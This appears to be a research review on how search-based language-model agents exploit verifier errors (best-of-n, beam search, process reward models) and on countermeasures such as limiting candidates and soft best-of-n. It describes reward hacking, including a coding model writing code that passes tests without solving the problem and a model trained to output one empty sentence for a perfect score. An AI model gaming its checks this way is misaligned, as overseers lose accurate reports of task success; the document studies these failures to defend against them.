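# Countermeasures against compounding verifier exploitation in search-based language-model agents

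## How verifier errors build up when an agent searches at every step

In a search-based language-model agent, a language model proposes several possible next steps and an automatic check, called the verifier, chooses among them. Developers use such agents to operate websites, write software, solve mathematical problems and control robots. The verifier may be a learned model that outputs a score, a second language model instructed to act as a judge, a suite of software tests, or a simulator that predicts an action's effects.

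Search often improves results because a language model's first suggestion is often not its best. But every verifier makes mistakes, and always taking the highest score tends to select candidates whose scores are too high. When the agent selects this way at every step, each mistake becomes the starting point for the next choice. To counter this, researchers have tried scoring fewer candidates, following the scores less strictly, combining or rotating verifiers, keeping some tests out of the agent's reach, and reviewing the full record of a run. How much any of these can help depends on the kind of mistake the verifier makes and how many times the agent selects.

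### A web agent with eight candidates per step

Suppose a web agent has to buy the cheapest waterproof boots in size 42 from an online shop. The language model receives the task and the current page and proposes eight actions, such as typing "waterproof boots" into the search box, opening the footwear menu, or clicking a banner that advertises "lowest prices". The verifier scores each action from 0 to 100. The program carries out the action with the highest score, and the model then proposes eight new actions for the updated page. A purchase might take 20 rounds.

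The base policy is the language model as it behaves before any selection. The proxy score is the verifier's number, and it stands in for true quality, which here means how much an action helps the agent get the right boots at the lowest price. If the verifier gives the banner a score of 90 because its wording matches the task, but the banner leads to a page of full-price sandals, its proxy score exceeds its true quality. Verifier exploitation is selecting or producing candidates like this. The trajectory is the full record of steps, tool calls and results in one run.

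Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built a working agent of this type in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*. Their verifier is a multimodal language model that estimates from screenshots how promising a page is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent tries up to five actions from each page, examines at most 20 pages per search, and can return to an earlier page if a branch looks poor. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on simulated shopping, classifieds and forum sites, search raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 18.9% to 26.4%. Koh and colleagues added search partly because an agent's errors compound with each step and a wrong action may be hard to undo. However, search with a flawed verifier also compounds errors, because later choices build on earlier ones that the same verifier got wrong.

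Search-based agents often choose among candidates using best-of-n or beam search. Best-of-n samples n candidates and takes the one with the highest proxy score. An agent can apply it once, to complete runs, or at every step, to single actions, as the boot-buying agent does. Beam search extends several partial solutions at each step and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used both methods with a process reward model (PRM), a learned verifier that scores partial solutions step by step. Its beam search samples 25 first actions, keeps the five best resulting states, samples five further actions from each, and continues until every surviving run has ended.

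### Exploitation without intent

The boot-buying agent selects the banner without any plan to deceive its verifier. The base policy would have proposed the banner occasionally anyway, and the search picks it because it scores highest. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the general point that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system on its scorer's mistakes, even if the model never changes and nothing in it represents the weakness.

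A coding model may also game its verifier deliberately, by recognising the tests that will judge its program and writing code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. The base policy is then producing candidates aimed at the verifier before any selection takes place. Sampling only one candidate removes exploitation by selection, but the model can still game the tests in that one sample. Selection makes gaming worse, because a gamed solution needs to appear only once among eight candidates to be selected.

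### How far the winning score overshoots

If all eight actions are equally good and the verifier adds normally distributed (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ, a typical score is about right, but the winning score is the one with the highest noise. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) cites the classical result that the expected highest score among n actions is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, where log is the natural logarithm. This bound holds for any scores whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

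For eight candidates, the bound is 2.04σ. A sharper version in the same paper, σ√(2(log n − (n−1)/n)), gives 1.55σ, and the exact figure for normal noise is 1.42σ. If σ is 10 points, the winning action's score is on average 14 points too high, even though the verifier is unbiased. The inflation grows slowly with more candidates, reaching 3.24σ at a thousand, a little more than twice the figure for eight.

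Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score partly reflects true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, calculates how much for a proxy score that equals true quality plus independent noise. The top-scoring candidate's lead over the average splits between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of eight candidates scores about 20 points above average, and 10 of those points come from quality. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points instead, the best of eight scores 32 points above average, and 6 of those points come from quality.

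Selection still helps in both cases. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026), a study of search with video world models, expresses the same result as a ratio. Under normal distributions, the gain from selection divided by the gain from a perfect verifier equals the correlation between score and quality. This ratio is the same for any number of candidates, so a larger pool yields higher true quality whenever the correlation is positive.

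### When selection lowers true quality

Such noise is harmless even if it is not normally distributed. If it is independent of quality and equally large for every candidate, a better candidate is at least as likely to win as a worse one. The top scorer is then on average no worse than a candidate picked at random, which is what an agent without a verifier would use. The noise wastes computation and makes the scores too optimistic, but it does not make the search agent worse than its base policy, provided that "quality" includes an action's effect on the rest of the run.

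Even independent noise can spoil the benefit of a larger pool of candidates if it has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises, because almost every extreme score then comes from an extreme error.

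They also simulated best-of-n with pools of up to 65,536 candidates. With normally distributed error, true quality kept rising. In five of six combinations with heavier-tailed lognormal or Student-t error, it rose at first, then began to fall at around 100 or 1,000 candidates. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose significantly above the average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that the proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal, so that further maximisation does damage. A web agent that compares eight actions uses a much smaller pool than those at which most of the simulated curves turned, so heavy tails alone are probably not its main problem.

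If a verifier makes larger errors on bad candidates, choosing the highest-scoring candidate can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose half of all proposed actions are good, with a true quality of 1, and the verifier always scores them correctly. The other half are useless, with a true quality of 0, and their scores are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The verifier is therefore right on average about both groups. A random pick is good 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of two candidates is good 60% of the time, but this falls to 50% with four candidates and 26% with eight, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a useless action that scores above 1 by chance. Kwa and colleagues construct a related case, in which unbiased, light-tailed errors that affect only middling candidates cancel the whole gain from selection in the limit of strong selection.

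When a verifier's errors are systematic rather than random, it overrates the same kind of candidate every time, and a larger pool only makes it more likely that one is present. Wahi gives an exact example with five possible outputs whose true qualities lie between 0 and 1. In one version, the verifier gives its two highest scores to poor outputs that the base policy rarely produces, and the top-scoring one has a true quality of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5%. In the other version, the verifier gives its highest score to a worthless output that makes up half of all samples. Wahi's probabilities and scores imply the following averages for best-of-n.

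| Candidates | True quality, overrated outputs rare | True quality, overrated output common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | below 0.001 |

When faults are rare, choosing from eight candidates happens to work best, and choosing from a hundred is slightly worse than not selecting at all. If a fault is common, adding any candidates makes the results worse, so a modest limit on their number offers no protection.

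The evidence on real verifiers mostly suggests that their errors depend on the candidate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that true reward fell under strong optimisation, which independent, light-tailed noise cannot explain. Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They concluded that a dependence between error and quality is the more likely explanation for the fall, although their sampling could not rule out rare extreme scores.

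Running a verifier repeatedly on the same candidates does not remove this kind of error. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), models had to pick the best of 128 candidates they had generated. More scoring compute reduced the variance of the scores, but the bias in the ranking levelled off. Scoring candidates in larger groups reduced variance even faster but could increase the bias.

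*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models an agent whose verifier only accepts or rejects candidates, as a test suite does. The agent submits a random accepted candidate. If 20% of candidates are correct and the tests accept 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, then 69% of accepted candidates are correct. More sampling makes the agent more likely to find something to submit, but it cannot raise the success rate above 69%. Repeated checks of one candidate are not independent, and a majority vote over them lowers the share of accepted candidates that are correct whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

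### What repetition does to a long run

Compounding is easiest to calculate for mistakes that the agent cannot undo, such as paying for the wrong boots. If each step carries a 2% chance of such a mistake, the probability of completing 30 steps without one is 0.98^30, or about 55%. A verifier that performs very well when tested on single steps can therefore spoil nearly half of 30-step runs.

Selecting among proposals can raise a much smaller error rate to 2% per step. Suppose one in 400 of the base policy's proposals is an irreversible mistake, and the verifier gives every such proposal the top score. An agent that takes the policy's first proposal makes the mistake on 0.25% of steps and avoids it in 93% of 30-step runs. An agent that compares eight proposals from the same policy encounters at least one such mistake on about 2% of steps and selects it each time, so only about 55% of its runs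 avoid the mistake.

The arithmetic assumes that the risk is the same at every step and independent between steps. If the verifier's fault affects only some tasks, more runs survive at the same average risk. For example, with a 4% risk per step on half of the tasks and none on the rest, about 65% of runs stay intact. Many mistakes are also reversible, and an agent like that of Koh and colleagues can go back from a bad page as long as the verifier gives that page a low score. But a wrong turn may lead to unfamiliar pages where the verifier is less accurate, which raises the risk as the run goes on.

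A second calculation measures how far selection moves the agent from its base policy, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made an output, averaged over the outputs the selecting agent produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to an output that has become about 2.7 times as likely. Researchers long gave the divergence of best-of-n as exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound.

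A version of the bound has also been proved for repeated selection, in which the agent chooses among n continuations, accepts one, and carries on from there. The bound adds up across choices, so it equals the expected number of choices multiplied by (log n − (n−1)/n). With eight candidates, one choice allows up to 1.2 nats and 20 choices allow up to 24.1. An agent that instead generates 160 complete runs and selects once needs the same number of scores, but its bound is only 4.1 nats. It would have to choose among about 79 billion complete runs for its bound to reach 24.1. Stepwise selection reaches this bound with far fewer scores because rejecting a candidate also rules out every continuation of it, much as in beam search. It also takes only 160 actions, whereas 160 complete runs of 20 steps take 3,200.

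These figures indicate how much exploitation is possible and do not measure harm. Mroueh shows that when a quantity's tails under the base policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a divergence of d nats can raise its average by at most σ√(2d). Applied to the verifier's error over a whole run, this allows an average overestimate of up to 6.9σ after the 20 stepwise choices and 2.9σ after the single choice. Both agents may stay well below these limits, and the divergence itself may be smaller than its bound. For example, Beirami and colleagues show that if a page offers only two plausible actions, equally likely under the base policy, one choice adds at most 0.69 nats of divergence, however many samples the agent draws.

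A smaller divergence can also do more harm than a larger one. Wahi considers three equally likely outputs, of which the verifier overrates only the second. A policy that moves 0.28 nats towards the first output lowers the overrated output's share from 33% to 15%, while another policy that moves only 0.013 nats raises it to 40%. The harm depends on whether selection moves towards the verifier's errors, and determining that requires a separate measure of true quality, not just the number of candidates or steps.

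### Two yardsticks for a countermeasure

The first criterion for judging a countermeasure is how much exploitation it resists. Researchers can test this directly by making selection stronger and checking whether true quality still falls while the proxy score rises. For agents, they can also count the runs in which an exploit succeeded. A lower proxy score by itself is weak evidence, because the agent may only have searched less.

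The second criterion is how much a countermeasure reduces task success and how much computation it adds. An agent that always takes the base policy's first proposal is immune to exploitation by selection, but it loses the benefits of search. Across nine agent tasks in Xia and colleagues' study, the base policy averaged 52.7 points without search, 61.5 when the trained PRM was used to choose the best of five complete runs, and 63.3 with beam search. Giving up search would therefore have lowered the average by 9 to 11 points.

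The extra computation did not always improve results. When an untrained language-model judge chose among five runs, the average score was 52.1, slightly below the score without search. Beam search with the PRM did worse than best-of-5 on four of the nine tasks, and on a maze task the score fell from 80 to 72. Over-selection at each step might explain such losses, but Xia and colleagues did not track proxy scores against true quality, so their results address only the second yardstick.

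Both measures also depend on how many times the agent selects during the test. A countermeasure that keeps the error rate at 2% per step does well if the agent makes one choice, but nearly half of all 30-step runs still fail if the errors are irreversible.

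## Limiting the number of candidates: beam search over reasoning steps

The simplest countermeasure is to generate fewer candidates, because a small pool is less likely to contain one that the verifier badly overrates. In the earlier example of a rare irreversible mistake that always gets the top score, cutting the pool from eight candidates to four raises the share of 30-step runs that avoid the mistake from about 55% to 74%, and cutting it to two raises the share to 86%. Fewer candidates also take less compute to generate and score. However, a small pool is less likely to contain a good step, so developers need a way to decide how many candidates to generate.

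Most experiments on this question apply beam search to the reasoning steps in written solutions to mathematics or exam problems. They test repeated selection, but a reasoning step, unlike an agent's purchase, changes nothing outside the text.

### A formula for the largest useful pool

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) models a single selection among n candidates. One candidate is right, and the other n − 1 are wrong, each with a true quality lower by Δ. The verifier's score for each candidate is its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

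The right candidate receives only one score, so on average the noise neither raises nor lowers it. But it inflates the highest of the n − 1 wrong scores by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) on average. Dalal and colleagues require the gap to be larger than this inflation:

Δ > σ√(2 log(n − 1))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit n̂ is about 2.6 candidates if the gap equals the noise, 8 if the gap is twice the noise, and 91 if it is three times the noise, so a moderately better verifier supports a much larger search. Dalal and colleagues' beam search generates k continuations for each of k partial solutions. A beam of width k therefore compares k² candidates, and the largest useful width is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

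Dalal and colleagues' model does not support their conclusion that search beyond n̂ makes results worse. The inequality compares the right candidate's average score with the average top score among the wrong ones, but whether search helps depends on whether it picks the right candidate more often than an agent without a verifier would. In the model, a blind pick from the pool is right 1/n of the time, and the highest-scoring candidate is right more often whenever Δ is positive. With Δ = 2σ and eight candidates, which is close to the limit, the highest-scoring candidate is right 71% of the time, against 12.5% for a blind pick. With 100 candidates, about twelve times the limit, it is right 32% of the time, against 1%.

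The fall from 71% to 32% comes from assuming that exactly one candidate is correct, however large the pool. A real base policy proposes correct steps at some rate, so a larger pool usually contains more of them. If one proposal in eight is correct on average and Δ is still 2σ, accuracy keeps rising far beyond n̂, from 12.5% for a single sample to 52% for the best of eight and about 91% for the best of 64.

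Dalal and colleagues describe their assumptions as pessimistic. Beam search loses the right path only if at least k wrong candidates outscore it, so they call the predicted width, n̂, a lower bound on the safe width. It therefore cannot also be the width at which harm begins. n̂ is better read as the pool size at which the best wrong candidate typically scores as high as the right one.

### Three models and two scorers

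The accompanying experiment used 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a benchmark that covers ten subjects in areas such as mathematics, medicine and logic. Three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered them in up to 24 steps, at beam widths from 1 to 4. These widths give 1, 4, 9 or 16 candidates per selection, and at width 1 the model simply writes one solution.

Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers. The first was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Each model scored its own reasoning this way, and lower perplexity counted as better. The second was MathShepherd, a PRM that estimates the probability that a step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over subjects.

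| Model and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama, PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

Perplexity gave no useful gain with any model, and Llama lost 5.4 points at width 4. With the PRM, all three models gained 3.4 to 8.9 points. Width 2 gave 62% to 96% of the gain at width 4, using a quarter as many candidates per selection.

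The results fit the general idea that a better verifier supports wider search. They are a weak test of the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ and inferred each scorer's limit from the same results. They also did not find a width at which the PRM began to do harm. They stopped at width 4 because a single run on one subject at that width took about a week on one GPU.

The evidence for losses under perplexity is also weaker than the evidence that it brought no gain. The standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. If the losses are real, independent noise of equal size cannot explain them. A more likely cause is that selecting for low perplexity favours certain kinds of wrong step, such as familiar phrases that do not fit the problem.

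Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly without search but incorrectly with a beam width of 4. The wrong path consistently had the better score. But beam search selects for high scores, so it tends to end on higher-scoring paths even when it corrects an answer. These cases alone therefore do not show that better-scoring steps are worse.

### Errors that a smaller pool does not remove

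Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of systematic errors in *Reward Under Attack*. They altered written solutions and recorded how the scores from two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The two PRMs had different weaknesses. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork PRM's by only 0.15. Deleting the question, which left no problem to check the solution against, lowered the score by 0.07 with Qwen and 0.20 with Skywork.

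Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution changed its score by at most 0.04 on average, but style mattered much more once a model had trained against the score. Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a smaller Skywork PRM as the only reward. The PRM's score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

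On problems from the following year's competition, the average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The rest of the gain is little evidence of better mathematics, because the model solved so few problems.

Training against the Qwen PRM failed in a different way. This PRM looks for wrong steps, and the language model learned to write a single sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and then stop. The sentence contained no error, so it received a perfect score.

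Search can only choose among what the base policy proposes, whereas training can move a model towards outputs it would almost never have written. Still, ordinary models often write empty or repetitive steps, which search can then select. *From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) includes a solution, selected by beam search with an ordinary PRM, in which the model finds the right answer, states it several times and then begins copying out the problem again. That solution uses 478 tokens (word fragments), while the one selected with another verifier uses 195. A PRM that checks each step for correctness is unlikely to penalise a statement that is true but useless.

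Limiting the pool does little against a preference like this if the base policy often produces the kind of step that the verifier overrates, as in Wahi's example, where the overrated output is common.

### When search falls behind repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran much wider searches with two 7B models on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Their verifiers were PRMs and outcome value models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. At each step the search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept.

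They compared this with repeated sampling, in which the model writes the same number of complete solutions without selection. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is right.

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. By 16 solutions, it had fallen behind, and at 32 its coverage was about 5 points lower. On MATH, search trailed at 32 solutions by nearly 30 points with PRMs and about 20 with outcome value models.

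The deficit was larger on harder problems. With DeepSeekMath and a PRM, search went from 8.5 points ahead to 11.6 points behind on the easiest MATH problems, and from 2.5 points ahead to 37.8 points behind on the hardest. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of solutions also favors search, because it generates roughly eight times as many steps for each solution.

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of candidates while keeping the number of surviving solutions at eight. Coverage did not improve with more candidates and sometimes fell. To find out why, they examined searches guided by an outcome value model with 64 candidates per step, and completed each candidate several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and problem set, the verifier at some step discarded every candidate that could still lead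 to the right answer.

Coverage favors repeated sampling, however, because it counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 solutions is right, even if nothing can identify which one. This suits tasks with a reliable final check, such as formal proofs, but most agents have to submit a single answer. Solutions from a beam search also share many early steps, so 32 of them explore fewer approaches than 32 independent ones, unless the search deliberately keeps them different. Some of beam search's deficit may therefore come from lost variety and would remain even if the verifier rarely made large errors.

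### Selecting only among finished solutions

An agent can avoid intermediate selection by writing several complete solutions and choosing once at the end. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared this with several kinds of search on 23 problem sets, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its accompanying PRM. Each method had to submit one answer.

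| Method | Accuracy (%) | Generated tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 finished solutions | 72.7 | 82 |
| Majority vote over 8 solutions, no PRM | 71.4 | 82 |
| One path, best of 6 candidates per step | 71.6 | 56 |
| One path, best of 20 candidates per step | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 paths with 6 candidates each | 71.8–71.9 | 202–210 |

The difference in performance between best-of-8 and beam search was not statistically significant, but beam search generated about two and a half times as many tokens. For an agent that follows one path, going from 6 to 20 candidates per step more than tripled the compute without improving performance.

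Choosing once also keeps the bound on divergence from the base policy at 1.2 nats, compared with 8.5 nats for a single path with six candidates at each of about nine steps. The single path's extra room for selection did not improve accuracy.

One reason is that the PRM's scores are less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search uses the early scores to decide which paths to abandon, whereas the most accurate form of best-of-8 uses only the last step's score. Even with that score, best-of-8 was about 7 points below the 79.8% accuracy that a perfect verifier would have reached by picking a correct solution whenever at least one of the eight was right.

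Cinquin and colleagues tested only one pairing of model and PRM, on solutions that averaged about ten steps. Choosing among complete solutions works less well on longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and the base policy gets each one right half the time, only about one complete run in a million will succeed, so choosing among eight runs is almost useless. If the agent instead used a perfect verifier to choose among eight candidates at each step, it would succeed about 92% of the time.

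*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this argument. Existing guarantees for best-of-n can worsen exponentially with the length of the solution. The paper proves a guarantee for a beam search that discards rarely sampled continuations, and the main search term in that guarantee worsens only polynomially with length.

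The search studied by He and colleagues ranks partial solutions by the language model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. Their proof assumes that the right partial solution is always more probable than its competitors. They also construct a case where this assumption fails and a beam of width 1 loses the right path at least 75% of the time, however many samples it draws. Selecting among partial solutions therefore helps on long tasks, but only if the intermediate scores are good enough to keep the right path in the beam.

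Choosing among completed runs is also a problem for agents that act on live systems. Unless the boot-buying agent can practice in a simulator, completing eight runs could mean buying eight pairs of boots.

### What a tight limit gives up, and how to set one

Zhou and colleagues ran the same beam search with different verifiers and with 4, 8, 20 or 100 candidates per stage. One verifier was an ordinary PRM, trained to judge whether steps are correct. Another, called a prefix utility model, was trained to predict how much a partial solution raises the chance that small language models will solve the problem. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 500 MATH problems.

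| Model and verifier | 4 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary PRM | 43.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prefix utility model | 57.4 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary PRM | 66.4 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prefix utility model | 71.8 | 71.8 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

With Llama and the ordinary PRM, searching over eight candidates scored 21 points higher than searching over 100. The same limit lowered the score by 13.6 points when the verifier was the prefix utility model. Replacing the verifier also helped more than any choice of limit, because with Llama, the prefix utility model scored higher with four candidates than the ordinary PRM did at any budget.

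The best limit also depends on the language model. With the same ordinary PRM, accuracy peaked at 8 candidates for Llama and at 20 for Qwen. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) attributes this difference to how often each model proposes viable steps. That rate affects the balance between two effects of adding candidates: the pool becomes more likely to contain a viable step, but also more likely to contain a wrong step that the PRM overrates.

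Developers therefore have to find the limit by experiment. Dalal and colleagues recommend comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems with known answers, and advise against wider search if width 2 brings no improvement. That is a sensible first check, but two widths may miss the trend. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language-model judge guided beam search with 4, 8 or 20 continuations per step. Performance rose with the number of continuations in every setting, but for one model answering science questions, search did worse than direct generation, especially with fewer continuations. A pilot with three or four settings, such as 1, 4, 8 and 20 candidates, would show how well search performs and whether adding candidates helps or hurts.

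The pilot should use complete runs on tasks as long as the real ones, since a fault that is rare per step may only appear over many steps. For each budget, developers can record the verifier's average score and the true success rate. If a larger budget raises the score but lowers the success rate, it is too large. If the success rate levels off, the smaller budget gives the same result with less computation.

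Small pilots can easily mislead. At a success rate near 60%, each budget must be tested on about 770 independent tasks before a five-point difference is twice its standard error. Using the same tasks for every budget usually reduces the number needed. Picking the best-scoring budget also tends to overstate its success rate. If four budgets are equally good and each is tried on 200 separate tasks, the winner will look about 3.6 points better than it is on average, so its success rate needs to be confirmed on fresh tasks.

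Score margins are an easier warning sign to obtain because they require no known answers. In 2,770 perplexity-based selections on biology questions, Dalal and colleagues found that the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of cases. In one of them, a wrong path beat the right one by 0.009. Margins this small can mean that the choice is close to random, although they also occur when two candidates are nearly identical or equally good. A large margin doesn't prove that the choice is correct, because a verifier with a systematic preference may score a wrong candidate well above a right one.

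A new pilot is needed when the verifier, language model or type of task changes. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the benefit of more continuations per path depended on how the PRM had learned to score partial solutions. Yu and colleagues found that searches had a larger deficit on problems at a difficulty level missing from the training data. With DeepSeekMath and an outcome value model, the deficit at 32 solutions on the hardest MATH problems was 23.9 points when the training data included that level and 32.8 points when it did not.

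The limit can vary within a search. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) describes a beam search that estimates the uncertainty of each partial solution, removes redundant ones and divides the next step's candidates among the rest according to those estimates. This can put computation where it is most useful, but it depends on sound uncertainty estimates. A verifier that is confidently wrong about a whole class of steps may give no sign of uncertainty.

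## Softening the choice among complete answers: regularized best-of-n

A tight limit on the number of candidates also throws away good ones. Other countermeasures keep a large pool but sometimes pick a lower-scoring answer, or subtract points from answers whose scores look unreliable. Researchers have tested these rules on a single choice among complete answers, which shows how well a rule resists exploitation in one selection but does not measure compounding.

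### The rise and fall of true quality

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They involve reward models, which are learned verifiers that predict which answer people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers and used these smaller models as the verifiers.

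As the number of candidates n grew, true quality rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence log n − (n−1)/n, the gain in true quality closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the verifier's errors offset that improvement as d grows. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the gain falls slowly as n increases. If quality peaks at 32 candidates, the formula predicts that the gain disappears at about 59,000. Gao and his co-authors chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

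More training data for the verifier slowly raises the peak. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality and up to 8,192 candidates. They trained verifiers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern held when they replaced best-of-n with a softer rule that weights answers exponentially by score. Softening can keep an agent near the peak, but it is not a substitute for a better verifier.

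### Four answers, one of them overrated

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study soft best-of-n as a hedge against overrated answers. The agent samples n answers with scores s₁ to sₙ and draws answer i with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how strictly the choice follows the scores. The rule is ordinary best-of-n when T is near zero and a random pick when T is very high.

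Suppose a verifier gives four answers the scores 90, 80, 50 and 10. The last three scores are correct, but the top answer, A, has a true quality of 30. The table shows how often each rule picks A and the average true quality of its picks. The last column shows what that average would be if A's true quality were 90.

| Rule | Picks A | Average quality, A overrated | Average quality, A worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
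| Best-of-4 | 100% | 30 | 90 |
| Soft, T = 5 | 88% | 36 | 89 |
| Soft, T = 30 | 49% | 49 | 79 |
| Soft, T = 300 | 28% | 44 | 61 |
| Random pick | 25% | 42.5 | 57.5 |

A temperature of 30 is about the best for this pool when the verifier overrates A. It then gains 19 points over best-of-4, but it loses 11 if A's score is right. Softening this much therefore beats best-of-4 on average only if the verifier overrates the top answer this badly in more than about 37% of such choices.

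The example also shows a limit of soft selection. It never makes a lower-scoring answer more likely than a higher-scoring one, so A keeps at least a 25% chance at any temperature. Any rule with this property can average at most 55 here, by picking between the top two answers with equal probability. Reliably picking the 80-point answer requires information besides the scores.

### Best-of-Poisson and the hacking threshold

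Soft best-of-n has two settings, the number of candidates and the temperature. Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. The agent draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many answers and takes the one with the highest score. It generates μ + 1 answers on average, but the selection is softer because the pool is sometimes small.

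Best-of-Poisson is meant to approximate the policy with the highest average proxy score for a given divergence from the base policy. That optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential function of its score. Sampling from it directly is impractical because the normalizing sum runs over every possible answer. If scores are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the optimal policy to reach the same average score.

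Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which stronger selection keeps raising the proxy score but lowers true quality. They present a theorem that, when each score is replaced with its percentile among the base policy's answers, average true quality changes direction at most once as best-of-n or best-of-Poisson selects more strictly. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem therefore allows for cases in which quality never falls, although the paper's title refers to the "inevitability" of reward hacking.

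The theorem is also too strong as stated, because it covers any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose answers are correct only if they score between the 40th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n is then right 40% of the time with one candidate, 48% with two, 3% with 24 and 63% with 1,000, so average quality changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of selection. For best-of-n, average quality does have at most one peak if true quality rises with the score up to some percentile and falls after it.

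### Tuning the choice with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for finding the threshold. It needs a calibration set of answers with both a proxy score and a measure of true quality, and it works as follows:

1. Replace each proxy score with its percentile in the calibration set.
2. For a given setting, use these pairs to estimate whether slightly stricter selection would raise or lower average true quality.
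3. Search for the setting at which this estimated change is zero, by repeatedly halving an interval or by Newton's method.
4. For best-of-n, round the result to a whole number of candidates.

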